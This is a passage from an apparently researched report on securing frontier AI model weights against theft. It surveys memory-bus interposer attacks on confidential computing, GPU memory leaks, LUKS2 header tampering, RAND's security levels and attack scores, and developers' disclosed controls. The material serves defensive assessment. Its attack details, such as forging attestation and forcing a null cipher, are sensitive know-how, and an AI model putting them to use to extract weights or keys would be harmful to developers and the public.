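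Servers normally use error-correcting memory, for which there is less evidence. 3mdeb got no usable result because the machine overwrites this memory when it starts. That doesn't prove the data disappears faster than it does from ordinary memory. Halderman and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker could move error-correcting modules to a machine that doesn't overwrite them.

All of these experiments targeted keys. Weights would be a harder target, partly because there are terabytes of them and partly because they lack the redundancy that makes bit errors in AES keys easier to repair. If 0.1% of the bits were wrong, about one in 60 two-byte weights would be damaged, and the experiments don't show how well the model would still work. A thief also can't simply pull out an accelerator's built-in memory and plug it in elsewhere. It is easier to take the key from host memory and the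 weights from the drive.

### Tapping encrypted memory

Confidential virtual machines have encrypted memory, which stops the 2008 attack because a module taken from the server holds their data only as ciphertext. In 2025, two teams showed that a person with access to the motherboard can still defeat this protection while the server is on. Each team put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory.

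Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, the first of their two attacks. It broke the attestation of SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a single program, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then extended its work to newer servers with TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in *TEE.fail*. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the first two attacks worked only on DDR4 memory, while the third reaches the latest confidential virtual machines.

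| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Technology it defeated | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects access to other addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Like LUKS, Intel's memory encryption uses AES-XTS, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The two attacks that only record traffic exploit this. Someone who taps a running server can watch the same addresses repeatedly. If a piece of data has only a few possible values, the observer can learn which ciphertext belongs to which value and then read the data. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signature, on a fully updated server that Intel's system still rated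 as trustworthy.

Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from the version of SGX that Intel built for PCs, whose encryption was not deterministic but covered only 512 MB. Servers needed up to 1 TB, and the new design also dropped the checks that detect changed or replayed data. In 2017, Yitbarek and colleagues had proposed dropping the same two checks to make memory encryption fast enough for general use. Such a design is a reasonable defense against someone who steals a memory module, but a much weaker one against someone who stays connected to a running machine.

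Battering RAM manipulates the signals to give the attacker's software access to memory that should be off limits. Intel (2025) describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects. Battering RAM follows BadRAM, a related attack that the same team published in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM gets past them.

An attacker with an extracted signing key can get a developer's key service to release the weights' data key to an unprotected machine, and then decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. A thief therefore wouldn't need to read the weights out of a GPU, which none of these attacks did. Chuang and colleagues did something close to this. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the checks while running GPU programs with no protection. The software they tested evidently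 didn't verify that the CPU and the GPU were in the same machine.

Better protecting the attestation key wouldn't be enough either, because in another test the team took a private key directly out of a running SGX program. The data key for a model's weights passes through the CPU's memory in much the same way, so it could be exposed.

### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but they say their products were never meant to resist this kind of attack. Intel pointed to a 2021 document in which it had said that its server memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against physical attackers. It didn't register WireTap or Battering RAM in the public list of security vulnerabilities, and it kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it won't provide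 a fix, for the same reason. It took the same view of a memory-aliasing attack reported by a group that included Battering RAM's first author.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops passive recording. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't update the memory encryption of existing processors, so they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

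Some users have changed how they check the servers they rely on. Many of the systems the team examined are blockchain networks, which let strangers join with their own hardware as long as it passes attestation. Some of these networks are now adding checks that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only specific processors from a list. A developer that knows exactly which servers it uses can likewise have its key service refuse every other machine, however convincing the attestation. A forged attestation would then fail unless the attacker had extracted the attestation key from one of the listed machines.

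AMD has also fixed at least one physical attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way for someone with physical access to run their own code on the processor's security chip. AMD released firmware updates for several generations of server processors between November 2025 and April 2026, before disclosing the problem in August. AMD may have treated this attack differently from TEE.fail because firmware could fix it.

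The companies treat attacks by a malicious host very differently, because confidential computing is meant to stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025, and AMD disclosed it in April 2026 with patches for three generations of processors. Customers have to check that their cloud provider has installed the patches.

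### From the laboratory to a guarded data centre

The researchers attacked machines in their own possession, with time to prepare and nobody trying to stop them. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A cloud operator already has that control, but a technician with five minutes alone in the server room might not.

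Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes (Schneier) to 15 minutes (*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum). Neither includes the time needed to reach the server. The post says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and argues that only this security protects the attestation keys. The post does not test that claim, but the claim fits the makers' own advice that customers should know how well a server is physically protected.

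The experiments establish the price of the equipment but not the cost of gaining access to the machines, and they provide no evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model this way. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard, and says that an attacker could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. If that is right, the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no such theft has occurred.

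### Data left behind in GPU memory

An attacker who can't touch the hardware may still be able to run a program on the same GPU. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that on many GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, such a program could read what another program had left in local memory, a small, fast area used for intermediate results.

An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card, leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a piece of work. When it ran a chatbot on a 7-billion-parameter model, this added up to about 181 MB per question, enough for the security company Trail of Bits to reconstruct the chatbot's answers with high precision.

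AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the problem as medium severity. The company created a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the registers between programs.

The demonstration targeted users' conversations rather than weights, and the attacker had to share a GPU with the victim. That is unlikely for a frontier model, since large models normally fill whole servers and leave no room for anyone else's program. The discovery matters more as evidence that nobody had thoroughly checked whether these GPUs cleared their memory after each program. Full-disk encryption does not protect data left in that memory.

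### Hiding the layout of the weights

Anyone who manages to copy a GPU's memory gets the weights in plaintext. *CloakLM*, from June 2026, tries to make such a copy useless by scrambling where the data sits in memory. It assumes the server running the model is trustworthy, including its operating system and drivers. The attacker is outside that server, for example on another machine or GPU in the same network, or has tapped the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

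An earlier attack, Hermes, reconstructed a neural network exactly from the data travelling between the CPU and the GPU. Another, TunnelS, used a modified driver to copy GPU memory from a machine that wasn't running the model. Both attacks were easier because AI software stores weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them. This lets an attacker with only the raw bytes work out where each layer begins.

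The software removes that order by filling the connection to the GPU with dummy traffic, loading the layers in random order, and scattering the weights across the GPU's memory in 2 MB pages, which it can reshuffle periodically. The model's own software can still find the weights because the GPU maps the addresses that programs use to the real locations.

The researchers tested the defence with three open models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. For the copied-memory attack, they gave the attacker the model's architecture and at least one correct answer to check guesses against. Without the defence, they reassembled up to 11 GB of a Llama model, or 16 of its layers, in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in the same time. A piece of that size takes up 32 pages, which can be in about 2.6 × 10^35 different orders.

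That number applies only to an attacker who tries orders blindly. A better attack might look for pages whose numbers seem to belong together, which would greatly shorten the search. The test didn't include such an attack. Eight hours is also a short time limit for someone who has already copied the memory and can work on it for months.

The evidence on the tapped connection is weaker. The researchers lacked the special hardware, so they recorded data transfers in software and simulated what a tap would capture. They targeted a small classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. After shuffling, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

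The defence did not measurably slow the model's answers when the software reshuffled the pages only about once every 1,000 to 1,500 rounds of work. Each shuffle took around 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading. For 2 TB that would be 37 minutes if the GPUs loaded one after another, though a real server would load several at once. The defence also raised the time to copy 48 GB out of a GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which might help a developer notice a theft but wouldn't stop a patient thief.

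*CloakLM* is meant to make theft harder, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy, because an administrator who controls the server can read the map and put the pages back in order. It could usefully supplement confidential computing, but it doesn't replace encryption.

### Disk headers that a hostile host can rewrite

A malicious host already controls a confidential virtual machine's disk, so it can interfere with the disk without an interposer. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* reported that eight confidential computing systems had relied on LUKS2 headers without checking them properly.

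The header specifies which cipher cryptsetup uses. Linux includes a null cipher, which ignores the key and returns the data unchanged. If the host changed the header to select the null cipher, the virtual machine would open the volume without an error and write its secrets to the disk in plaintext. The machine's memory would still be encrypted and its attestation would still be valid, because neither protection covered the header.

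The volume would behave normally, so nobody working inside the virtual machine would have reason to suspect anything. If the machine downloaded model weights and stored a local copy on such a volume, it would expose them to the host. The weights would not leak this way if the developer had encrypted them separately and the machine decrypted them only in memory.

Seven of the eight projects had released fixes before Trail of Bits published its findings. The eighth, Confidential Containers, was not yet using the affected code in production. Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. It recommends copying the header into protected memory first and using only that copy, so that the host can't swap it after the check. Two of the projects, from Flashbots and Fortanix, then verify an authentication code that only someone with a secret key could have computed. The other five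 compare the header's settings with a list of safe ones. A third option is to include the header in the attestation, so that the key service can accept or reject it.

cryptsetup itself has only a partial fix. The change in version 2.8.1 covers only keyslots, and the program still accepts a null cipher for the data, because its maintainers want to keep older volumes working. They told Trail of Bits that LUKS isn't meant to guarantee integrity in this setting. Developers who want that guarantee have to add it themselves. Customers also have to update their key policies to reject the unpatched versions.

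Wichelmann, Wilke and Eisenbarth, in *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation*, had already warned cryptsetup's developers that the header has a checksum but no signature, so a host could make the virtual machine use a slower version of AES that leaks information through its timing. The data would still be encrypted correctly, and the owner would notice only some loss of speed.

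Both findings result from using an encryption format designed for stolen disks to protect against a hostile host. The owner of a stolen disk never opens it again, but a confidential virtual machine opens its disk every time it starts, and the host may have changed anything on it since the last start.

Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes another attack, in which a host could prepare the encrypted volume itself, keep a copy of the key and give the volume to the virtual machine as if it were new. The owner therefore needs signed evidence that the key was created inside a protected machine.

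Unlocking a disk through a virtual TPM has a similar weakness, because two customers who use the same public operating system image can produce identical measurements. A host could start its own copy of that image, with its own login, and the TPM might release the key. Red Hat recommends releasing the key only during early start-up, when nobody can log in, and tying data volumes to a specific machine.

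Red Hat sees no good solution in Linux at present for replay, in which the host restores an older version of part of the disk. A signed hash protects finished weights, but the operating system's files are a bigger concern, since a host might be able to restore an outdated program with a known flaw and use it to get into the machine. A developer can reduce that risk by starting the machine from a fixed image that the attestation covers and keeping as little as possible on a disk that the host can rewrite.

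## Threat assessments of weight theft by security experts

Laboratory experiments test one method of attack at a time, but a developer also needs to know which other methods exist and who could use them. RAND's 2024 report on model weights addresses both questions, and later proposals build on its scale of five security levels.

### How RAND scored the attacks

The 32 people RAND interviewed included company security staff, government specialists, six security experts from industry, ten people with other experience at frontier AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND listed a method of attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. Most of the published cases come from other industries, such as banks and power companies.

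RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by the staff, time and money behind one operation. Experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each group. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts draft scores, held workshops, and settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions. It discarded any score that known attacks contradicted. Here are five of the 38 methods.

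| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an accomplice hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

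Even the most capable states score only 3 for exploiting a flaw in encryption or authentication, while a criminal group scores 4 for buying an insider's help. RAND expected only a few states to be able to break a basic encryption scheme. Two AI companies found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in 2026, so the scores in the last row may already be too low.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with the defences of SL1, the lowest security level, which already includes encrypted weights. The 4 for bribery therefore rates the criminal group's chance of success against a company that encrypts its weights in storage.

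### The five levels and what they require

Each level names the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks, on a best-effort basis |
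| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | At least 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Weights and keys on machines that run nothing less secure |
| SL4 | States' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing, with the key generated and stored only in the TEE |
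| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights only on a completely isolated network or in special hardware, with no way to recover a lost key |

RAND asks for encryption at rest from Security Level 1 (SL1) upwards, but says that SL1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. A LUKS volume with 256-bit AES also meets SL2's requirement for cipher strength. But SL2 forbids copying the weights so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", and an unlocked LUKS volume does not prevent that. RAND lists disk encryption separately, as a measure for laptops and other company devices.

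At SL3 the attacker may be an employee with permission to use the weights, so RAND recommends that nobody have direct read access. Researchers could instead use functions that the security team has reviewed, work in a room with no outside connections, or run their own code on a server that sends out very little data. RAND's example limit for the server is 400 KB per hour, at which copying 2 TB would take about 570 years. A thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At one-tenth the size, copying would still take about 57 years.

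This limit doesn't protect encryption keys, because a 64-byte volume key would get through the same connection in less than a second. A thief who already had an encrypted backup could then decrypt it. SL4 prevents this by keeping the key inside the TEE, where only audited and signed code can run and may output only the model's answers.

RAND also wants the trusted execution environment at Security Level 4 (SL4) to resist physical attacks. It noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not, and Nvidia still excludes such attacks from its threat model. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", so it is unclear whether a developer using today's GPUs could claim SL4.

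For SL5, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. The new device would hold the weights and use them to run and fine-tune the model, but could not output them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The specification also calls for a casing that meets Security Level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

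### Disk encryption against the nine categories

RAND groups its 38 methods into nine categories but doesn't say which methods disk encryption would stop, so the assessments in this table are inferred from how volume encryption works. They assume the server has unlocked its volume to run a model, unless the entry mentions a locked drive.

| Category and number of methods | Examples | Effect of disk encryption |
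|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting out-of-date software or flaws that the maker doesn't know about | Does nothing, because the intruder's code reads plaintext |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Phishing, guessing passwords | Does nothing if the stolen login can read the weights; a strong passphrase stops guessing on a locked drive |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws or backdoors in login or encryption software | Hinders an attacker who gets past the storage system's permissions but has no key; does nothing if the flaw is in the encryption or the key service |
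| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Forgotten copies, wrong settings | Hinders, if the forgotten copy is also encrypted and the thief has no key |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Prompts that make the server run code, imitating a model from its answers | Does nothing |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Wiretaps, side channels, malware on isolated networks | Does nothing in most cases; hinders a wiretap between a server and its remote drive if the server does the decryption |
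| Physical access (7) | Stolen devices, planted USB sticks, armed break-ins | Stops the theft of locked drives; hinders the theft of whole servers; does nothing against a device planted in a running machine |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Tampered software, suppliers with access to data | Does nothing against tampered software on the server; stops a storage or repair company that never gets the key |
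| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | Does nothing against insiders who can read the weights; hinders those who only handle drives |

Disk encryption helps most against physical theft. RAND describes a 2007 robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and took server equipment. If such servers have encrypted volumes and get their keys over the internal network, the thieves get ciphertext. Encryption is less useful when the attackers stay in the building, because they can force an employee who has access to unlock a server. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

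RAND notes that an attacker can get around drive encryption by filming the password or copying the contents of memory, and concludes that encryption alone can't keep sensitive data from someone with physical access.

Disk encryption would probably have protected the data in two of RAND's cases of extra copies. A US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept the records of 17.5 million people on a laptop that was later stolen, and a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick with security plans in the street. In another case, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of internal data in 2023 because an access token gave its users too many permissions. Encryption at rest doesn't prevent this kind of exposure, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid token.

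Attackers can also target the encryption keys. Some of RAND's experts said that a few people in operations, legal or compliance roles may have emergency access to every key. RAND is especially worried about this route, partly because some of these people know little about technology. Many experts think side channels are too slow to leak terabytes of weights, but they could leak a key.

### How much the scores can support

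RAND's catalogue is good evidence that many routes to the weights exist and that encrypting the disk leaves most of them open. It doesn't show how often attackers use each route. Each score applies to a single operation, so a method with a low score can still be dangerous if many attackers try it. For example, ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, since fixing one flaw stops everyone who relied on it. RAND also doesn't estimate how many attempts a developer should expect.

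Under RAND's definition, a successful attack only has to bring the attacker closer to the weights, so the score of 5 for social engineering doesn't mean a criminal group has an 80% chance of stealing the model. The group might get an engineer's password and then fail at the next step.

The scores also don't measure how much each defence reduces the risk, because RAND's experts scored attacks against one standard set of defences and didn't repeat the exercise with a defence added or removed. They agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones matter most. RAND's report therefore supports treating encryption at rest as a basic requirement, but not claiming that it cuts the risk of theft by a particular amount.

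RAND thinks its assessment may underestimate the threat, partly because attackers probably know methods that the experts don't. The assessment also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A developer whose own government wants the weights would have a much harder time protecting them.

### Disagreements about the scale

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed slightly about SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, in which case developers wouldn't need confidential computing to protect weights. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND looked for compromises between these views, so the upper levels are less certain than the precise lists of measures suggest.

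Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that weights can't be secure unless developers cut this number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND argues that restricted interfaces can ease the conflict, because they let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. The experts were also divided over limits on outgoing data. Some thought these could prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail and hinder legitimate work.

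SL3 covers both criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, although stopping them takes partly different defences. RAND says it grouped them because they cost about the same to defend against. It also acknowledges that fixed levels may lead companies to work through the list and neglect their own particular weaknesses. It chose fixed levels anyway because a theft could harm the public, and policymakers need a way to compare companies' security. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

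Almost all the experts agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production in 2024.

### Assessments since 2024

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a later guide to AI security, lists commercial products that developers can use. It is less careful than the 2024 report, and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The interposer attacks of 2025 contradict this claim, at least for the Intel and AMD processors that researchers tested.

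In July 2026, RAND adapted its framework to cover developers' know-how, with 44 methods of attack and a separate five-level scale. Disk encryption protects know-how even less than it protects weights, because much of the know-how is in people's heads.

The most detailed proposal for SL5, the top level of the original scale, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and security researchers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

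Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Only "Weight Enclaves" within that network would have direct access to the weights. Nobody could write and run code interactively in an enclave, and physical limits on its connection would stop anyone from sending the weights out even if other defences failed. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them.

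Current chips don't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory and verify code. Chips also can't yet prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Developers would have to negotiate with chip makers early, because makers can't add such features to a finished design.

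The draft still leaves a clear role for encrypted drives. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, and any transfer too large for its outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media. A drive in transit is locked, and its key can travel separately. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that relying on physical transfers might make training one model at several sites impractical, and they leave open whether long-distance network connections could be secure enough.

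*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks priorities for the whole field, based on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Government policies to deter theft by other states ranked first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Neither confidential computing nor the module was among the six most cost-effective priorities. Encryption at rest was not among the ten most important, perhaps because the participants see it as standard practice.

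Three of the authors have a commercial interest in these rankings because they work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which tests AI companies' security. Specifications for such testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness, and Irregular helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

These assessments also aren't independent. Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols advised RAND on the 2024 report and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Bolina also contributed to the Task Force's work, as did two others who had advised RAND, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The assessments' agreement that confidential computing matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of experts would be.

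The Task Force cannot make developers follow its draft. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on security standards for frontier developers, but these would also be voluntary.

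## What developers, cloud providers and regulators report

RAND recommends that developers encrypt their weights in storage at every security level. Outsiders mostly learn about a developer's security from what the developer chooses to publish, so it is hard to tell whether developers follow this advice. Anthropic has published more detail than most.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) are separate from RAND's SL scale. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protection to models that might significantly help someone with basic scientific training make, for example, a biological weapon. In February 2026 these models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

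Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, lists ten notable controls that protect the weights of ASL-3 models. The company's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 lists the same ten. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how each control works.

| Control | How it works | Whom it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights | Anyone copying weights over the network |
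| Second-person approval | A colleague has to approve each request for access to weights | A lone insider, or a hacker using one employee's account |
| Software allowlist | Employees' devices run only approved programs | A hacker who gets malware onto a laptop |
| Hardware security keys | Logging in takes a physical token that doesn't work on fake login pages | A hacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password |
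| Device authorisation | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems with weights | A hacker with a stolen login and their own computer |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Cloud policies stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the secure area | An intruder or insider moving a copy somewhere less protected |
| Short sessions | Powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | A hacker who has taken over a session |
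| Network segmentation | Separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | A hacker who starts from a weaker system |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Anyone who leaves traces |
| Network source rules | Sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved networks, even with a valid login | A hacker using stolen credentials from elsewhere |

Disk encryption is not among the ten controls. Most of them work against someone who has taken over an account, a laptop or part of the network. Disk encryption would not stop that person from reading the weights on an unlocked volume.

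### Why disk encryption might go unlisted

The absence of disk encryption from the ten controls is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't encrypt its drives, because the list covers notable controls rather than all of them. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. It described four at length and summarised others briefly, partly because security professionals already know them. In that summary, it mentioned encryption once, as a network security measure, and also listed procedures for securely destroying old storage media. Under the safety policy in force at the time, Anthropic also expected encryption to be part of the protection around weights.

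Amazon, Google and Microsoft encrypt data at rest in their main cloud storage services by default, normally with 256-bit AES, so model weights stored there are encrypted without the developer having to ask. By default, though, the provider manages the keys and decrypts the files for any account that has permission to read them.

Anthropic holds security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which require outside auditors to examine a company's controls. These audits commonly cover encryption, but the public can't tell from a certificate which copies of the weights the auditors checked.

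Anthropic very probably encrypts its weights in storage. It hasn't said publicly who holds the keys, whether the files stay encrypted once the volume is unlocked, or how many of its servers use confidential computing. Those details determine whether encryption would stop a storage administrator or a cloud operator, and Anthropic may have good reason to keep them private. It removed some text about second-person approval from the February reports, citing public safety.

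### How limits on outgoing data work

In 2025, Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. The limits rely on the large size of the weights. At 10 megabits per second, sending two terabytes takes 18.5 days, compared with 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. RAND advises developers to assume that a copy a tenth of the size could be enough for a thief, so the table includes both sizes.

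| Speed of the outgoing connection | Full 2 TB | A 0.2 TB copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 18.5 days |

A limit like this has to cover all the servers together. If each of 100 servers had its own limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief who controlled all of them could send a different part of the model from each, and sending 2 TB would again take 4.4 hours.

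Servers that only answer users could have a very low limit on outgoing data, because text is small. A token is roughly four characters, so servers that generate 10,000 tokens per second send out about 40 KB of text per second, or 0.32 megabits. At that speed, sending 2 TB would take about 19 months. Engineers also have legitimate reasons to send out much more data, such as copying new versions of a model to other data centres, making backups and collecting logs.

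Anthropic found that limiting outbound data forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. It expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and sees the limits as preparation for that.

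The limits only slow a transfer, so someone must still notice and block it. They do not protect against a thief who carries a drive out of the building, but disk encryption covers that case.

### The attackers Anthropic doesn't claim to stop

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security for criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. The February risk report leaves three groups out of scope:

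- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of attacks or by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop such attacks themselves
- sophisticated insiders.

The third group, sophisticated insiders, is larger than its name suggests because Anthropic's definition doesn't require technical skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't promise that ASL-3 will stop the employees in the best position to copy unlocked weights, although second-person approval and monitoring should still hinder them. Anthropic writes that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

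Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers out of scope. Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is more credible than a claim of strength would be. Its statement about other developers deserves less weight because Anthropic can't inspect their security.

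### What other developers have said

In a 2024 post, OpenAI said its research systems required several people to approve access to the storage that held sensitive weights, made that storage reachable only through private network connections, and allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations. These controls overlap with Anthropic's. In another post that year, OpenAI called on the industry to develop accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip, but it did not describe this as something it was already using.

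More recent reports about OpenAI cover staffing and physical security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and tented spaces to close off parts of its offices. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and has warned investors that people using false identities have applied to work there.

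Google DeepMind ties its security goals to RAND's levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework call for higher levels for models with more dangerous capabilities and leave the choice of measures to the security team. Google has also announced a way for customers to run Gemini models in their own data centres, using Nvidia's confidential computing. The customer controls the building and the servers, so Google has a stronger reason to protect the weights while they are in use than it has in its own data centres.

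Microsoft, which develops models and hosts other companies' models, was more explicit. Its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework requires encrypted weights, among other measures, for models it rates as high-risk. For the most dangerous category, Microsoft expected to need physical limits on bandwidth as well, and acknowledged that security practices for such models still had to mature. The framework is a commitment about future models and doesn't show that Microsoft has put each measure in place.

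None of these statements would let an outsider work out who could decrypt a particular copy of the weights.

### Can a cloud provider take the weights?

Developers also rely on other companies' security. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and ran a government version in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that model weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own safety policy.

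1. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights were in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the long list of regions where customers could use Claude.
3. A senior executive could give such a team practically unlimited physical access, for example by having someone alter the access logs or by directing a new copy of the model to a machine the team had prepared.
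4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights in readable form.

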